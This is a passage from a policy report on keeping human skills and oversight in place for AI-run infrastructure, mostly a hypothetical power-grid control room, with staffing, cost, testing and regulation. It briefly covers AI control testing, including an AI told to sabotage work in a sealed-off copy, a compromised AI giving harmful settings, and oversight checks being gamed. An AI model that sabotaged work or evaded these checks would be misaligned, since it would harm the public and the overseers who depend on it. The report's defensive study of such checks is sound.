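The staffing figures below are for the hypothetical control room, and one person can appear in more than one row if the jobs don't happen at the same time.

| Skill | Failure path it blocks | Able people needed | Who should employ them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe shutdown | A brief stop | 10, or two on each crew | The utility |
| Restart and manual operation | A long stop, or a fault in a shared model | 14 | The utility, with relief from a shared reserve |
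| Independent measurement | Plausible advice from bad information | 12 field staff, or six crews of two | The utility |
| Fault diagnosis | A missed harmful order, or a suspect AI that nobody can withdraw | 5 | The utility for network faults, a shared reserve for model faults |
| Writing specifications | Small errors that add up, or loss of control over AI development | 2, plus a shared team | Mostly a shared reserve |
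| Repairing tools without AI | A long stop, especially after an attack | 3 | A shared reserve |
| Teaching | None directly, but it keeps the other skills going | 3 | The utility and a shared reserve |

For a power network, safe shutdown usually means holding it steady, and turning everything off is a last resort. Nobody from outside could arrive in time to do this, so every crew needs to know how.

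To be ready for a restart, the utility needs more than the eight able dispatchers in the original plan. If a quarter of them are away at any time, a staff of 11 would provide eight on average, but at least eight would be available only about 71 percent of the time. With 14, that rises to 96 percent. These figures assume that absences are independent, but a flood could keep half the dispatchers at home at once.

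Independent measurement means checking the equipment itself, for example by clamping a meter around a cable and comparing the reading with the AI's figure. It is probably the cheapest skill on the list to preserve, and it will still be useful if the utility changes its AI. It also helps with fault diagnosis, because a dispatcher who doubts a sensor needs someone to go and take a reading.

Diagnosing faults takes knowledge of both the network and the model. The people who know the network have to be local, and five of them taking turns can keep one on call at all times. Very few people will understand a particular model well enough to find a flaw in it, but they can usually work remotely, so utilities could share them.

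Engineers can write most specifications months before anyone needs them, so utilities can easily share that work. Each utility still needs a few people who know local details, such as which nursing homes have generators and why a certain transformer has a low limit. An AI company also needs people who can write specifications, to decide what its safety tests must cover.

People may have to repair tools without AI. After an attack, somebody has to rebuild the control software, network diagrams and telephone links that dispatchers rely on. If the programmers use a coding assistant built on the same model as the AI dispatcher, an order to withdraw that model removes both the dispatcher and the assistant they would use to repair its replacement.

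The rule gives teaching no value because teaching doesn't directly stop a blackout. But every other skill depends on teaching once the people who have it now retire, especially if AI takes over the junior jobs in which people used to learn, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns. Teachers also have to keep up with the work itself. A sample programme in the IAEA's training guidance has instructors qualify in the trade they teach and spend at least 32 hours a year in the plant. It makes sense to fund teaching as part of the cost of each skill it supports.

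A total headcount can hide a shortage in one of these roles. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a machine-learning conference where submissions rose by 59.8 percent between 2024 and 2025 and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 31.9 percent, so their average load grew from 11.6 papers to 14.1.

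### Own staff or a shared reserve?

Sharing experts is much cheaper than having every utility employ its own. If ten utilities each keep a black-start team, they pay $20 million a year in total, while two shared teams would cost $4 million. If each utility has an independent 5 percent chance of needing a team in a given year, three or more will need one in only about 1.2 percent of years, and they may not need it in the same week.

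That calculation fails if all ten run the same AI, because a single fault could then black out all ten and leave eight without a team. A shared reserve therefore works well for local failures but poorly for a fault that affects all ten, when a lack of expertise could do the most harm. Outside dispatchers also need time to arrive, possibly on roads without working traffic lights, and they won't know the local network.

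A reasonable compromise is for each utility to employ enough people to restart and run its own network for the first three days, while the reserve provides relief crews and the rarer specialists. The reserve's dispatchers must also be able to work without the AI, or the reserve won't be a real safeguard.

There is some precedent for public funding. In 2007 Schank and colleagues advised the US Navy to spend $30 million to $35 million a year to keep more submarine designers at one of its own research centres than its current work would support. Their survey of suppliers found that most looked safe on any single measure, such as staff age, but some were at risk on several. Neither this proposal nor their earlier suggestion that Britain collaborate with other countries was for an emergency reserve, so nobody can yet point to a working model of one.

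Utilities could also use a reserve as an excuse to employ no experts. A separate IAEA publication warns that nuclear operators may lose knowledge when they outsource work. A utility needs enough expertise of its own to know when to call the reserve and to recognise bad advice from it.

### Objections to the cost

Under the value rule, even terrible disasters may seem too unlikely to matter. In the earlier example of a shared fault, skilled dispatchers reduced the frequency of a week-long regional blackout from once in 1,000 years to once in 20,000. If that blackout affected 100 million people and cost $100 billion, their skill would be worth $95 million a year, or 95 cents per person. For a utility serving 350,000 people, that comes to about $330,000 a year, which adds little to the $25 million that ordinary blackouts already justify.

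The rule can include rare disasters, but it is only as accurate as the estimate of how rare they are. If the true chance is ten times higher than estimated, the utility's share rises to $3.3 million. An average also hides how large a single loss can be. The $25 million a year for black start represents a $500 million loss about once in 20 years, which might bankrupt the utility. For skills like this, a fixed minimum is safer than a calculation of average cost. In Gan and Gan's illustration, an organisation that bears the full harm of its errors can guarantee catching at least half of them during any interruption. This guarantee adds nothing to its costs with the two weaker automated checkers and about 15 percent with the best one.

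A more serious problem is that the utility won't bear most of the loss. If it pays only 5 percent of the cost of a blackout, black start is worth $1.25 million a year to the utility, less than the $2 million it costs. The utility would let the skill lapse even though keeping it is worth $25 million to everyone together. With these figures, the utility would keep the skill only if it bore at least 8 percent of the loss. In Gan and Gan's illustration, an organisation must bear 6.1 percent of the harm before it invests in human skill at all, or 3.4 percent if the same amount of downtime comes in longer interruptions.

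Skilled people can also leave. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) presents a mathematical model of firms that decide how much work to leave to AI. Because workers take their skills with them, a firm may invest less in those skills than it would if nobody could leave. One firm may even train people while an otherwise identical firm hires from the same pool. But if workers care enough about learning, firms may compete for them by offering jobs that build skill, so mobility can also increase investment. That could help utilities recruit, though a dispatcher with rare skills has few other potential employers. A regulator will probably have to require utilities to maintain the most important skills, or make them pay more of the losses they cause.

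Preserved skills may also become outdated as the system changes. If the utility builds a network that only an AI can run close to its limits, people trained on the old one may be unable to keep everyone supplied. The IAEA tells managers to consider how long knowledge will stay relevant before paying to preserve it. This favours skills based on physics, such as measuring a current or balancing an isolated section of grid, over familiarity with one vendor's screens.

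Uncertainty about the future is a weaker reason to drop a skill if the skill takes years to rebuild. If the utility drops cost-optimised dispatch and turns out to need it, it can recover the skill in 30 days, but if it lets its last teachers go, rebuilding may take several years and require outside experts. Pendleton and colleagues similarly argue that problems with AI in infrastructure generally will become difficult and prohibitively costly to fix once the technology is built in. When the figures are close, the utility should therefore keep the skills that are slow to rebuild and drop those it can recover quickly.

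Finally, the utility might do more good by spending the money on better protection layers, as is often the case for error detection. Suppose $0.8 million a year pays for extra sensors and a simple program that blocks overloads, and together they prevent 70 percent of the harm from undetected errors, saving $2.1 million. Human checking can then save at most the remaining $0.9 million, which is less than its $1.5 million cost. The utility should buy the equipment first and keep a smaller checking team for errors that the equipment can't measure.

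The objection is much weaker for restart. A relay can disconnect a line in a fraction of a second, but it can't decide which district to reconnect first or find out why a diesel generator won't start. Some of the money the utility saves on checking should also go to the people who choose the protection settings.

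## How can preserved skills be kept in use and tested?

People keep a skill by regularly using it without the AI, and a utility can only find out whether they still have it by testing them without the AI. The nuclear and aviation industries have done both for decades, largely in simulators. There is less evidence for newer measures, such as having people enter their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. The law requires pilots and reactor operators to prove their skill repeatedly, while European rules on AI oversight mostly require an organisation to appoint competent people.

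### Simulators and requalification

New reactor operators in the United States train for 18 months before the federal regulator tests them, according to Southern Nuclear's *National Safety Month* (2021). To keep their licence, they must pass an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years. The IAEA describes formal authorisation of control-room staff as standard practice in all its member states that run nuclear plants. The US Navy has been stricter. In Electronic Design's *The System Isn't Always To Blame; Look At Who's Operating It*, a veteran of its nuclear programme recalls that operators had a lecture and an emergency drill almost every day, and that an outside board examined them all for three days every year.

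Nobody has compared these plants with similar ones whose operators get no retraining, so the benefit is hard to measure. But Morrow and Hughes Green consider regular training and realistic simulation essential where operators rarely perform critical manual actions. The airline pilots in the Boeing 747 study had more trouble with mental tasks than with flying by hand, so dispatchers probably need more practice at diagnosis and planning than at operating switches.

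Simulator training needn't take much staff time. The hypothetical control room needs 14 dispatchers for a restart. If each spent eight days a year in a simulator, the total would be 112 days, or about half of one employee's working year. The simulator and its instructors would cost extra.

A simulator contains only the faults somebody programmed into it. It should include partial failures, such as a screen that shows some readings correctly and others an hour late. The NRC has studied how degraded digital controls affect reactor operators, because a system can mislead people without failing completely. Companies are now adding AI to nuclear training simulators, according to Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators*. This could make exercises more varied, but a utility shouldn't let the model that runs its network also write all the tests, since it may leave out faults it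 doesn't recognise.

Backup equipment needs testing too. In 2015, operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania found that a switch on a backup shutdown panel wouldn't open a valve needed for cooling, because a wire had come off. The plant had tested the panel periodically, but a gap in the tests left the fault undetected, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Remote Control at Nuclear Power Plants*.

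### Working without the AI

Simulator days are occasional, so Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people regularly do their ordinary work without AI. The colonoscopy studies give mixed evidence on whether part-time practice is enough, and the theoretical minimum amount of practice doesn't settle the question either. A utility will have to guess at first how much practice its staff need, then increase it if drill results get worse.

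In the control room, running the network by hand costs an extra $100,000 a day in fuel. If each of the five crews did this for one twelve-hour shift a month, it would add up to 30 days and $3 million a year. Running only a tenth of the network by hand, while the AI ran the rest, would cost closer to $300,000, but the crews wouldn't practice coordinating the whole system.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, to limit fatigue and reliance on the AI. Rotation preserves a skill only if people rotate into work that uses it. A dispatcher who alternates between watching the AI and writing reports about it gets a break from monitoring but doesn't practice dispatching.

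Engineers can also build practice into the automation. In a 2026 IEEE Spectrum essay, an engineer explains why the team behind a digital control system for an American nuclear plant deliberately left manual steps in its automated sequences. Operators who only supervise gradually lose their feel for the plant and their mental picture of it, according to a summary of the essay in AInauten News' *AI Efficiency Could Cost Us the Next Generation of Experts* (2026). Automation also tends to hand back control just when it runs into problems. The essay describes one engineer's experience, so it can't show how much skill the manual steps preserved. *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024) similarly treats automating control-room procedures as a safety question, because it could change how well operators perform.

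The step left to the operator should require the skill being preserved. In a sequence for restoring a power line, the AI could stop before the last breaker and leave the dispatcher to work out how much load will follow, then close the breaker. Just pressing "continue" would give the dispatcher little practice at this. Manual steps also add delay and chances for human error, so they don't belong in sequences that have to finish within seconds.

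### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

On an ordinary approval screen, the dispatcher sees the AI's proposed action and answers yes or no. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people record their own decision before they see the AI's. This keeps them from anchoring on the AI's answer and gives the utility a record of what they would have done alone. At risky moments, the screen could also prompt the dispatcher to name the assumption an approval rests on, or show several options instead of one.

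The evidence for this is encouraging but indirect. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, working alone before asking for help was associated with greater improvement, but may not have caused it. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. Busy dispatchers who dislike a screen may type anything to get past it.

At three minutes each, asking about all 300 orders would take 15 hours, which is longer than the twelve-hour shift. Asking about 15 of them would take 45 minutes. The utility could pick some at random and the rest from the orders that could do the most damage.

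A better screen won't help much if managers reward speed. Mitchell and colleagues would therefore also remove output targets that discourage scrutiny, enforce breaks, and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. They recommend combining several measures but don't test the combination.

### The 72-hour test

A utility can test whether it could run its service for 72 hours without AI, under stress, with the people and tools it currently has. For the test to be sound, the utility has to settle several things in advance.

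| What to settle | Example for the control room |
|---|---|
| Triggers for taking control from the AI | The AI loses sensor data, its orders start to swing back and forth, a line nears the current at which its relay trips, or staff suspect tampering |
| Authority | Any dispatcher can take control from the AI. The shift leader decides how long it stays off. The security team investigates but can't veto an urgent safety decision |
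| Target takeover time | The network is steady and within its limits after 20 minutes |
| Tools that remain | Conventional control screens, relays, printed diagrams and telephones |
| Conditions for the AI's return | Engineers have found the cause, and the AI has proposed orders for a set period while people ran the network |

The triggers should include a dispatcher's sense that something is wrong, even if no instrument confirms it. Otherwise staff may wait for proof until it's too late. The test should also be longer than a two-hour drill, which might never require a handover. A 72-hour test spans six shifts and five handovers, so crews have to tell each other about unfinished repairs and sensors that may be faulty.

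A hypothetical exercise at a chemical plant shows what the test might reveal. For three years, AI has optimised a high-pressure distillation column and sorted its alarms. It then begins to recommend more aggressive settings, the column oscillates, and the security team notices suspicious behaviour in the AI's software. The operators switch it off and expect to steady the column within 15 to 30 minutes. But they have lost the dashboard that summarised the safety margins, the alarm list is much noisier, and newer staff don't know the normal manual settings. One junior operator has never run the column without the AI and has only seen it done in training slides. Steadying the column takes considerably longer than expected. The exercise is useful as a script for a drill, but because it is invented, it can't show how often real plants would struggle.

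A full test on a live system is expensive and can cause the accident it was supposed to prevent. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether its turbine could power the cooling pumps after a loss of electricity. In the control room, three days of manual operation would cost $300,000 in extra fuel. If the test also had a 1 percent chance of causing a $50 million blackout, that risk would add $500,000 in expected damage. With well-practised crews, the chance might be 0.1 percent and the expected damage $50,000. The test is therefore most dangerous when staff have lost the most skill, which is also when the utility most needs to test them.

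A sensible utility would first talk through the scenario, then run all 72 hours in a simulator, then have people run part of the real network. Only crews that had passed those stages would take over the whole network, on a mild weekend, with the AI ready to resume. If they needed the AI back, the drill would end and count as a failure. Success would show only that they can manage a mild weekend, so the utility would still have to test them on the ice storm in the simulator. Hospitals have less freedom to withdraw AI from patients who might benefit from it, but they can test clinicians on past cases.

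### Counting the errors that escaped review

Drills don't show what people catch in ordinary work. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies re-examine random samples of AI-generated code, data analyses and records of how training runs were monitored. For each item, the company would record what human review it had received, how much AI had helped with that review, and any defects, including how serious each one was and whether people found it during review, before use or after use. If defects become more common while the level of review stays the same, the work probably needs more oversight.

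The same method would work for switching orders. The AI dispatcher issues about 18,000 a month. Suppose staff catch 40 faulty ones, most of them minor, and experts later re-examine a random 600 of the orders that went out, which takes 100 hours at ten minutes each. If the experts find two more faults, about 60 faulty orders probably escaped that month, and staff caught 40 percent of the total. Because two is such a small count, the number that escaped could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 217, and the staff's true catch rate anywhere from 16 to 85 percent. To narrow that range, the utility would need to combine several months of samples, or plant deliberate errors as well.

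Chan and colleagues rate this as the most laborious of their oversight measures. People can disagree about what counts as a defect, and checks designed around human mistakes may miss AI mistakes. They suggest that companies start with easier measures, such as how much time staff spend on oversight and a list of what AI may do without approval. A company can also instruct an AI to sabotage work in a sealed-off copy of its systems and count how often its safeguards detect the sabotage. This test shows whether the company can catch sabotage, but not whether it keeps up the same checks in daily work.

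Mitchell and colleagues would look for warning signs in the approvals themselves, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the AI's work gets more complicated. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees. Companies also have a reason to keep the results secret, since poor ones could embarrass them. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting some of the more sensitive measures to governments confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

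### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act mainly creates a duty to appoint an overseer. Its oversight articles require competent staff but set no practical test, pass mark or retesting date. Under this year's amendment, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. In electricity supply, the high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component, so a utility might argue that an AI system that schedules power falls outside it.

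CISA's 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control, written with the US National Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and others, deals more directly with lost skills and the need for a fallback. But operators are not legally required to follow it.

Aviation requires pilots to prove their skills. Under the standard US rules, an airline captain must pass a proficiency check at least once a year. Since 2019, airline pilots have also had to train in a simulator for manual flying, stalls and unreliable speed readings, the combination that the crew of Air France 447 failed to handle.

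NERC's mandatory standards require North American grid operators to train yearly in restoring the network. Utilities must also verify that operators can perform each important real-time task, but only "at least once", with a further check when the task list changes. A dispatcher who passed once could therefore still count as capable ten years later. If a utility removed manual dispatch from the list because an AI now does it, the utility wouldn't have to verify that skill at all.

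According to Morrow and Hughes Green, the newest American nuclear rules, completed in 2026, also require applicants to show in realistic normal and abnormal scenarios that operators can do what the plant's design requires of them. The depth of the regulator's review depends partly on whether the plant needs people to act in an accident or can reach a safe state without them. Regulators could treat AI-run systems similarly, and require more proof of human skill for a power grid than for a chemical unit that can safely shut itself down.

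### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot perform the oversight the policies call for. The policies then legitimise faulty algorithms, because an agency can point to a person in charge instead of showing that the algorithm is fit to use. Similarly, after a blackout, the utility could say that the shift leader in the control room was qualified and had the authority to switch off the AI at any time.

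*Keeping an Eye on AI* accepts much of this. It warns that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, and that some oversight may not be humanly possible. But it argues that oversight doesn't require one person to judge every output as it appears. Developers can look for a gradual decline across thousands of decisions, and compliance staff can force changes to the system. A dispatcher who can't check 300 orders a shift could work alongside an engineer who sees from a month of data that the transformers are running hotter. The framework also distinguishes taking over when an AI fails from the more demanding task of catching its errors. People might be able to take over even where Green is right about catching errors.

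Mitchell and colleagues add that breaks, planted errors and later audits can still work when an overseer's judgement is failing, because they don't depend on that person noticing the problem. This is a good reply to the claim that oversight is hopeless, but it doesn't help if the law never requires these measures.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The agency would then submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before adopting the algorithm. Requiring a utility to prove that its staff can oversee its AI would apply part of this proposal to infrastructure. If staff found only 30 percent of planted errors, the utility couldn't present their oversight as its main safeguard, and would have to retrain them, add protective equipment or give the AI less authority.

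People can also game a requirement to prove their skills. Mitchell and colleagues note that measures of oversight are subject to Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to aim for it. Dispatchers might learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at spotting real ones, especially if their own managers plant the same kinds every year. An outside board like the Navy's could devise new errors each time, as long as it could still find examiners who can run a network by hand.
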